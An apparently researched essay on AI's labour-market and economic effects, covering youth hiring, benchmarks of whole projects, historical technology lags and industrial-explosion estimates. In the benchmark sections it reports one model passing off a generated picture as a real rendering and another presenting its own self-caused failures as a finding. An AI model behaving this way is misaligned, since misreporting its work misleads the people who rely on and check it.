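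There are other reasons for caution. Employment in jobs more and less exposed to AI had already diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the recent gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. The researchers' own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the method used, and the researchers don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

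Even if AI caused the whole 21-point gap, that would amount to at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% over the same period, and employment grew by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks twelve possible signs that AI is transforming the economy, and in May seven of them showed no evidence of it.

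### France and Canada

French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI* (2026), a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for France's central bank, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen further since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that junior hiring in office jobs fell by 28%, and that the jobs easiest to do from home are also the easiest to automate.

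But fewer permanent contracts also ended in France, and firms that use AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms. When few people leave their jobs, employers have few vacancies, which is hardest on people looking for their first job. Hiring and firing have also been low in the United States, so some of what looks like automation may be the result of low turnover. Occupations that recruit graduates could suffer most, because young people enter them later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered that explanation, but found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

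Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused Canada's decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. But SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites further American and British studies that found hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI has fallen since 2022.

Firms may not be using AI deeply enough to affect total employment. In a spring survey of about 7,000 French firms (Genre and Parpais, 2026), two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, but only 31% of the users had seen productivity gains so far. They expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that it is too early to determine the total effect on jobs.

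### No rise in unemployment

In May 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes his analysis. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there was roughly one vacancy for each unemployed person. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers.

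McCrory's finding is compatible with the fall in hiring of young people. Statistics on unemployment by occupation normally classify people by their last job, so a graduate who never got a first job in software doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. Young people can also take other work or stay in education. McCrory's figures are good evidence against mass dismissals, but they could easily fail to show that a profession has become harder to enter.

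McCrory thinks AI has had little effect because its abilities are so uneven. There is no occupation listed in O*NET for which Claude handles every task, and people with more expertise get better results from it. He doesn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year from now. Amodei's forecast has more than three years left, so it hasn't failed yet, but the evidence so far is against it.

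### Whole projects

The labour-market studies concern what firms use AI for, which can lag far behind what AI can do. The Remote Labor Index measures ability more directly by giving AI systems complete freelance projects. It has 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The average project represents about 25 hours of professional work worth around $580.

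Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, and it has risen steeply.

| Best result | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| At the index's release, about a year ago | 2.5% | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

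The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the figure for Fable 5. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the figure for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Cost isn't much of an obstacle. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the two other models it tested, far less than the human work cost on average. Quality was a bigger problem. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a real rendering. An AI judge that the center built to save money passed GPT-5.5's work almost three times as often as human judges did, partly because the AI judge couldn't use the design software well enough to inspect the files.

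The center also found that projects that took people longer were no harder for AI. Current models can finish some kinds of digital art or coding work in minutes when a person would need hours, yet they fail to transcribe a piece of music. So AI won't necessarily automate short jobs before long ones, and firms may struggle to predict which of their tasks it will be able to do next.

A score of 41% doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of remote jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that projects in such tests are well defined and largely self-contained. An employee also has to work out what the client really wants, keep track of what colleagues are doing and notice when the brief is wrong.

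Epoch AI has tested AI on its own staff's work, which is closer to an ordinary job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, judged by the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. The best models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch AI tested in November, including these two newer ones, met the employee standard.

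An AI that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix its mistakes, so the employer saves some time but keeps the employee. This could change quickly. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and an AI meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It gets everything right on only 35% of attempts, but improving to 99% on each requirement would raise that to 90%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore turn an assistant into a replacement, and the effect on jobs could stay small for years and then grow suddenly. Hong and colleagues have already seen such a gain on one task. Fable 5.1 became good enough at making basic charts that they dropped the task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates it in daily work.

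### Able to do the work, but not doing it

The gap between what AI can do and what it is used for can be large. The White House Council of Economic Advisers has a staff of about 35. Jason Furman, an economist who once chaired it, estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people with today's AI could do most of what the council did under him. He thinks AI could do 95% of the work he did there as a junior staffer in the 1990s, when he mostly wrote memos and analysed data. It couldn't do the chair's job, which consists largely of meetings, speeches and testimony to Congress.

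Furman's account fits the payroll evidence, in which young workers fall behind while experienced workers don't. But he doesn't think seniority itself determines who is at risk. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House body, spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions, and he thinks most of them are safer than some senior economists at his old council. His account is also only one person's estimate, and colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version of it.

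Freelance work should be among the first to show a change, because clients can switch to AI without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with the online freelance marketplace Upwork, describes a shift in what clients want, with larger budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI. This suggests that clients are buying new combinations of human and AI work as well as replacing people. It doesn't show that freelancers as a group are better off, because other projects could be declining.

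### How the prediction has fared

Parts of Epoch AI's prediction have held up well. AI performs a steadily wider range of tasks, and firms use it for many kinds of ordinary work, but it still struggles with judgement and coordination. Explosive economic growth hasn't begun, so waves of automation could still come before it.

The waves of automation haven't arrived. The closest thing to one is the fall in hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI, which is small compared with the whole workforce and may have other causes. Epoch AI expected job losses to provoke public concern, but the concern has come first. DG Trésor cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk.

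The prediction that science would speed up only after AI had mastered messy, real-world work has been less accurate. AI research has accelerated while experienced office workers have mostly kept their jobs. Furman also points to mathematics, where AI has been solving problems that Paul Erdős left open. Both fields need little besides reasoning and computers, so they would have counted as relatively easy to automate under Epoch AI's own method of sorting tasks. Epoch AI's main example was a medical scientist, and laboratory research may still follow the order it predicted.

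Epoch AI's claim about full automation remains untested, because people still direct research even at the leading AI companies. Many ordinary jobs could disappear before AI can run a research programme by itself. The clearest sign of this would be rising unemployment among experienced office workers while AI companies still needed human researchers.

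## How long do new technologies take to change an economy?

Firms use AI for much less than it can do, and they were just as slow to adopt earlier inventions. Steam power, electricity and computers all took decades to have much effect on productivity. If AI takes as long, mass automation and abundance could still be decades away, however quickly AI improves.

### Steam, electricity and computers

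James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. According to *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), steam contributed little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Steam fulfilled its potential only when better, high-pressure engines arrived after 1850. Despite the period's famous inventions, Britain's total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew by only 0.6–0.8% a year between 1830 and 1860.

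Electricity's economic effects were delayed for a different reason, which the economic historian Paul David described in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 there was little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and didn't supply half until about 1920.

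A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts running at the same speed. Owners therefore built several floors around the engine. When they first bought electric motors, many just put one large motor where the steam engine had been, which saved them little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then spread the machines out in the order the work required and run each one only when needed.

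That usually meant a new building, and *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that replacing "still serviceable" factories was unprofitable. American manufacturing productivity finally accelerated after the First World War. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes this to the new electric factories, which needed less capital as well as less labour.

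Computers had a similar delay. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Many of the productivity gains of the 1990s came from technology that firms invested in in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*.

| Technology | Starting point | When productivity responded | Approximate lag |
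|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | Little before 1830, most around 1870 | 60 to 100 years |
| Electricity in American factories | First power stations, 1881 | Early 1920s | 40 years |
| Computers in the United States | Microprocessor, about 1970 | Mid-1990s | 25 years |

The lags in the last column depend on where one starts counting, so extending them to predict ten or fifteen years for AI is unreliable. The first commercial computers went on sale in about 1951, and counting from then would make the computer's lag about 45 years, longer than electricity's. AI's lag could be counted from the first research programmes of the 1950s or from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Crafts also doubts that computers were slow. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, he finds that they were already contributing a relatively large amount to growth before 1995,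 and suggests that the puzzle is why economists expected more so soon.

Broader evidence suggests that lags have shortened. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied how 15 technologies spread through 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but they adopted newer technologies faster. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had narrowed the gap with rich ones in how soon a technology arrived, but had fallen further behind in how much they used it. So a technology can now reach a country quickly and still take a long time to change how most people there work.

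### The productivity J-curve

Productivity statistics can make the delay look longer than it is. When a firm reorganises around a new technology, its staff spend time redesigning processes and learning new skills. This work creates something valuable, but statisticians mostly don't count it as investment.

Suppose a company with 100 employees produces $10 million of output a year. It takes ten of them off their usual work for two years to redesign the business around AI, and output falls to $9 million. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although those ten people are building something useful. When they return to their old jobs, output rises to $12 million. Measured productivity jumps by 33%, but the company is only 20% more productive than it was at the start. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like a letter J.

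Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). They estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16% above the official figure after adding the hidden investment connected with research, software and computer hardware.

Jason Furman thinks some firms are now on the downward part of the curve. In an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), he divided firms into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but haven't benefited yet, so their productivity has fallen. Most haven't started using it on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and become much more productive.

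The J-curve is a convenient excuse for disappointing results, because a firm that wastes its money on AI has the same initial dip as one that invests wisely, and they can be distinguished only by whether a rise follows. Some of AI's contribution to abundance might also never appear in GDP, which, as RAND points out, largely ignores the value people get from free services such as search engines and chatbots.

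### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did. They call electricity and the internet "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

In their account, researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model, and developers then turn it into products. After that, people have to learn to use the products, and getting the full benefit requires changes to organisations and laws. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first step. The later steps depend on how quickly people can learn, negotiate and experiment.

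Even developing a product is slow when mistakes are dangerous. DeepMind's AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to learn to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because developers couldn't let them practise on busy roads until they were fairly safe. Training data can also be hard to get, because much of what workers know is unwritten and companies may refuse to share sensitive records with an AI developer.

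Law and liability add further delays. Doctors can be sued for malpractice, which discourages them from handing decisions to a chatbot. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. The share who asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They cite air traffic control as an example of how bad these delays can get, since it still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious to everyone.

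#### The case in 2026

AI has improved a great deal since they published the essay, but Narayanan hasn't changed his mind about the economy. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) argues that the last step has barely begun. He thinks AI's economic potential already exists, and that firms would take a couple of decades to realise it even if models stopped improving.

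One of his reasons is reliability. An AI that is right 70% of the time might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, in which case a firm can safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, in which case somebody has to check everything. Most benchmarks would give both the same score. Narayanan's team measured reliability separately in models released over about two years, and found that it rose by only five or ten percentage points while accuracy rose sharply.

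Another reason is that AI often speeds up a part of the job that wasn't limiting how much people got done. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code and delivering the result, and estimates that writing code was about a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, an engineer could finish 1.5 times as much. If the firm also halved the time everything else took, the engineer could finish three times as much. As with the electric factory, much of the gain depends on reorganising the work around the new technology.

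The evidence from AI companies is harder to fit into this account. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up, then AI has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Faster coding alone couldn't do that if coding were only a third of the work. Either AI is already helping with the other two-thirds, or model development involves more coding than ordinary software engineering does. Either way, an AI company can reorganise its work much more easily than a hospital can.

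Narayanan calls his framework correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, breaks the historical pattern. In 2025 he and Kapoor thought AI researchers were nowhere close to this. He now takes seriously the possibility that it will happen soon, but he doesn't think it would put everyone out of work. A self-improving AI could still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years, to prove that a drug works.

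In November the two of them started a research organisation, STABL, to study these bottlenecks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue again that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will. They are also testing whether AI can do open-ended AI research. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced.

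### Why AI might spread faster

AI reaches users through phones and computers they already own, without new wiring or buildings, so a company can release a better model to hundreds of millions of people in a day.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion", because people can have access to a technology and hardly use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT got its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users were choosing them on any given day. But use of reasoning models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 and made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. This supports the other side, since a software update removed an obstacle to use, whereas a factory owner in 1900 had to physically change a bad layout.

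AI might also handle much of its own adoption. Scott Alexander suggests that a capable AI could install itself and train the staff, which would remove one of the main things that slowed the adoption of computers. Unwritten knowledge may be less of an obstacle too. In the blog post *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous writer theahura (2026) proposes paying people to record themselves at work and training the next model on the recordings. theahura thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people do, including managing other AIs.

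That goes too far, because even a perfect AI lawyer would need a court's permission to practise. But greater capability would help with several obstacles on Narayanan's list. Reliability is the clearest example, because a model that rarely fails needs less checking, less redesign of the work around it and perhaps less insurance.

The best argument for faster adoption may be that it doesn't require old firms to change. The factory owners David described waited because their old buildings were still useful, but a new competitor wouldn't have that reason to wait. A company that relied on AI from the start could skip the reorganisation and take customers from companies that were still planning theirs.

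How long this takes depends on how fast the new companies can grow. Suppose they start with 1% of an industry whose total size stays the same. If they double every year, they will have half of it in less than six years. If they grow by 20% a year, reaching half will take more than 21 years. Doubling every year seems possible in software or advertising, where a new company needs little more than computing power and customers. Such growth is much harder to imagine in hospitals, where newcomers need buildings, licences and patients' trust, or in housing, where they need land. AI might therefore transform some industries within a few years but take decades to transform others.

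### AI in the economy so far

People have taken up AI quickly. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor think this comparison is misleading, because a PC was expensive and people used AI only occasionally. They cite an estimate that Americans spent between 0.5% and 3.5% of their working hours using generative AI in August 2024.

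They also dismiss a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. They argue that these were curious early users, and that a year later the number had apparently grown only to 200 million. Growth has since sped up, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. The objection that most users have changed little about how they work still applies.

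Firms are further behind. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that business use is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Similarly, in the French survey described earlier, fewer than a third of the firms using generative AI had seen any productivity gain. The equivalent of redesigning the factory would be a law firm that let AI handle routine cases from start to finish and changed how it hired, charged and supervised as a result. This is far less common than a solicitor asking a chatbot to draft a letter, but surveys that record only whether a firm uses AI count both in the same way.

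#### Output

AI has affected American output mainly through companies building data centres and shareholders spending some of their gains. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated these effects with the Federal Reserve's main economic model. Spending on data centres and their equipment is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026 it was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but imported equipment accounted for about one percentage point of that, and imports don't add to GDP. He concludes that the building boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when the effect of higher share prices is included.

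An earlier calculation by Furman seems to show a much larger effect. In 2025 he calculated that, without investment in data centres and information technology, the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of that year (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). But that calculation removes one kind of spending and leaves everything else unchanged. Less building would also have meant fewer imports and probably lower interest rates, which would have encouraged other investment. The newer estimate allows for these effects, but it may be somewhat too low because the Federal Reserve's model tends to produce small effects and can understate the true ones, as Furman warns in *What If?*.

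The White House also reads too much into the building boom. It calculates that AI investment added 1.3% to GDP at an annual rate in early 2025, and suggests that this rules out the lowest forecasts of AI's eventual effect, which are around 1% over ten years. But those forecasts are mostly about AI's effect on productivity, and building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody later finds a good use for its chips.

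#### Productivity

Furman sees signs that AI has raised productivity but calls them "debatable and not large". He told Feng that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. American productivity grew by about 2.1% a year over that period, or roughly 14% altogether, so AI would account for about one-thirtieth of the growth.

Some economists doubt even that. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD, whom Feng also interviewed, calculates that total factor productivity has fallen in 2026. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the recent rise in productivity disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. Carollo and colleagues accept that productivity growth has picked up but think the causes mostly predate generative AI. They still expect large and lasting gains later.

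None of this is strong evidence of how fast AI will eventually spread. In 1885, four years after the first power stations opened, electricity had almost no effect on productivity. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy in ten years should also expect small effects after four. Large gains at the 10% of firms that Furman thinks have mastered AI would be stronger evidence, especially if their competitors began to copy them or lose business to them.

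Furman himself forecasts that annual productivity growth will rise from about 1.5% to about 2.5%. This would be a great success by historical standards, but it wouldn't bring abundance soon. If working hours stayed the same, output per person would take about 65 years to grow fivefold, instead of 108. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) writes that the whole process could take a century and calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" so far. He suspects that society resists change more than it did during the Industrial Revolution.

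### Military lags

Long lags would delay mass automation, abundance and any country's attempt to dominate by outgrowing everyone else. They would delay a government or AI company that used its lead directly less, because it would have to reorganise only itself.

Narayanan rejects the idea that countries are racing to some AI milestone, because the economic rewards depend on adoption afterwards. This is a good argument about wealth but a weaker one about hacking, because a few dozen people with the best model might do a great deal of damage while the rest of their country was still learning to use it.

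Armed forces can also be slow to adopt new technologies. Britain first used tanks in battle in 1916. By 1940 France had roughly as many tanks as Germany, but Germany had organised its own into armoured divisions that worked closely with aircraft, and France fell in six weeks. It took 24 years for anyone to use tanks that effectively, and most of the delay was in organisation and tactics. Peacetime purchasing is slow too. The United States chose the design of its F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015.

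A government in a hurry can move much faster. Scientists in Germany split the uranium atom in December 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945, less than seven years later. The US government built a new organisation to develop the bomb, spent whatever was necessary and didn't wait for ordinary firms to find a use for nuclear physics.

Reliability is a bigger obstacle in war than in most businesses. Narayanan thinks today's AI agents can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high and working without human supervision. The stakes of attacking another country's nuclear weapons are extremely high, so generals would want people to check the plan, or specialised systems that had been tested for years. Either would lengthen the lag. But a reckless government or an AI acting for itself might accept a much higher risk of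 failure.

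## What does material abundance need besides cheap intelligence?

People would still need houses, food and nursing care even if every firm learned to use AI tomorrow, and thinking alone produces none of these. The best-known promises of abundance therefore all include a way to use cheap intelligence to produce physical goods.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects scientific advances to bring abundance. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he predicted "radical abundance" and a new golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years. In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he hopes for cures for perhaps all diseases, fusion power, better batteries and new superconductors. Cheap, clean energy would then make other things cheap. In *The Future of Intelligence*, a conversation with the mathematician Hannah Fry, he says such energy would allow desalination plants almost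 everywhere. He treats sharing the wealth as a separate problem. In a July post that Reece (2026) quotes, he asks what economic models would help everyone thrive in a "post-scarcity world".

In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's Sam Altman expected intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, and thought robots might eventually run the supply chain that builds more robots. Elon Musk relies on robots most directly. His company Tesla is developing a humanoid called Optimus, reportedly with a target price of $20,000 (Binder 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*).

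### How far thinking alone can go

If a ten-hour journey involves six hours by train and four on foot, making the train instantaneous would still leave four hours of walking. Improving the train can therefore make the journey at most 2.5 times as fast.

The arithmetic is the same for an economy in which the elasticity of substitution between thinking and everything else is 0.5. If AI makes a share $s$ of the economy's inputs free and unlimited, and the other inputs stay the same, output rises by a factor of $1/(1-s)$. It doubles if $s$ is half and rises 2.5-fold if $s$ is 60%. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the formula for any elasticity $\sigma$ below 1:

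$$\text{gain} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

| Inputs that become free and unlimited | Output at elasticity 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2%) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work (a third) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of all inputs | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 60% | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

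The one-third share of GDP for cognitive work is a rough estimate. Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that pays for work someone could do remotely on a computer. Their preferred elasticity is 0.3.

In most of this table, thinking alone could not produce the fivefold rise in output that abundance requires. AI would have to make nearly 98% of all inputs free at an elasticity of 0.3, 80% at 0.5 and 42% at 0.75. Nobody knows the elasticity between human physical work and superhuman thinking, so the limit is much less certain than the formula suggests.

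The table also assumes that nobody changes jobs. If an economy had equal numbers of office and physical workers, and AI replaced all the office workers, they could move into physical work and double its supply. At an elasticity of 0.5, that would raise the ceiling from 2 to 4, provided there were enough tools and the newcomers could do the work. A country could therefore get noticeably richer without robots, but only if its office workers took physical jobs.

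### Weak links

Economists call an input a weak link if it holds back everything else. The idea goes back partly to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened a few rubber seals. Better engines would not have saved it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses computers as another example. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute.

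Jones and Tonetti think past growth came mainly from removing weak links. They estimate that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. But they also estimate that if American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, and had only improved the machines doing the old ones, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. This second estimate depends on how many tasks firms automated each year, which Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call "heroic".

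They then use the model to simulate the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The second simulation requires machines to improve at bricklaying and nursing as fast as they have at computing.

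Jones adds that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because an attacker needs to break only one link. An AI that is superhuman at programming and mediocre at everything else wouldn't make people rich, but it could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. This supports the view that AI could become dangerous well before it brings abundance.

### Intelligence saturation

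*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) models the economy as two sectors. The intelligence sector covers everything people can do remotely, and the physical sector covers everything else. Surgery and classroom teaching belong to the physical sector even though they take a lot of thought. Each sector combines labour with its own kind of capital, and the economy needs the output of both.

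In this model, intelligence helps people make better use of labor, machines and buildings, but it adds almost nothing once that use is close to the best possible. Better software can reduce waste in a car factory, but the presses still have a maximum speed. A better recipe improves dinner, but somebody still has to cook it. AI could write superb teaching materials, but students may still need classrooms. During the pandemic, American school districts that taught online did significantly worse than those that kept classrooms open.

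AI could reach this limit quickly because it is getting cheaper much faster than physical equipment. Kording and Marinescu estimate that the price of a given AI ability halves every six months. The price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, which amounts to halving every 13 years, and the decline is slowing.

Their evidence that intelligence saturates is weaker than their argument. They point out that people with very high IQs aren't proportionately more successful, and that information technology never added more than one percentage point to annual growth. But differences among humans are weak evidence about an AI far outside the human range. They also take the elasticity between the two sectors from studies of labour and capital in manufacturing, which measure a slightly different relationship.

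The bigger gap is that much of the model holds physical capital fixed, while a clever enough AI could design cheaper robots or faster ways to build. It could also turn some physical tasks into virtual ones, as when a video call replaces a visit to the doctor. Either change would raise the limit on output, and better robots or building methods could remove it.

### Machines that build machines

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the conditions under which growth would accelerate. At present, machines and workers complement each other, so a second factory is of little use without people to staff it. This changes if machines become a good enough substitute for workers, with an elasticity of substitution above 1.

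In the simplest case, robots can do everything. Suppose each robot produces output worth half its own value per year, the economy reinvests 40% of output, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 10% a year (0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1), even without new inventions. If inventions also raise each robot's output, growth keeps accelerating, as in Forethought's equation for outgrowing the world.

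Automating research without automating production has a less certain effect, which is a problem for Hassabis's route. Trammell and Korinek use an economy-wide estimate of about a third for $r$, the measure of returns to research. With the population growing 1% a year, automated research would then raise long-run growth per person only from about 0.33% to 0.5%. In semiconductors, $r$ may be about 5, enough for an explosion if that field depended on nothing else. A burst of research could also lead to capable robots sooner, which might be its largest effect on abundance.

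80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* similarly concludes that the intelligence explosion "fizzles out" without robots once everyone has a hundred experts checking every small decision. If robots are available, it can lead to an industrial explosion, in which factories and robots build more of both.

Binder estimates the speed of such an explosion by calculating how fast US industries could together copy themselves if robots did all the labour. He uses government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He keeps the production methods of 2017 and assumes no new technology except AI that can do human cognitive work. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, a later instalment of the underlying analysis, allows for better methods and estimates a faster explosion.

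| Estimate | Main assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | General-purpose robots cost under $10,000 (30% annual growth) | 2.6 years |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Factories take two years to copy themselves, and three-quarters of them do so | 2.5 years |
| Binder | Half of output goes into growth | 20 months |
| Binder | Nearly all output goes into growth | About 1 year |
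| *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* | Producers choose methods that suit fast growth | 4–8 months |

These rates apply to an economy that has already automated physical production. Binder expects the first doubling to take several years, because today's economy has hardly any autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. Investors would outbid consumers for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. More people might work in factories during the boom.

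Consumption could also fall for a while because so much output would be invested in growth. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. If that share fell to half, consumption would drop by 37.5% and take over a year to recover, even with output doubling every 20 months. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Growing that much at the same pace would take about five and a half years, on top of the slow start.

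Governments might also put growth ahead of consumption. Binder expects countries to reinvest most of their output to avoid falling behind one another. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. A country could therefore build an overwhelming arsenal before its people saw much of the new wealth.

The explosion can also happen without the abundance. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which robots can replace workers in making machines but not in making what people consume. The number of machines then grows rapidly, while consumption still depends on human workers.

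### General-purpose robots in 2026

The industrial explosion needs robots that can do most physical jobs, and these don't exist yet. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, and at that rate it would reach about 64,000 in 2026, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing because they could do little useful work. Robotic arms are far more useful, and manufacturers make far more of them, about 570,000 a year, but production takes roughly eight years to double.

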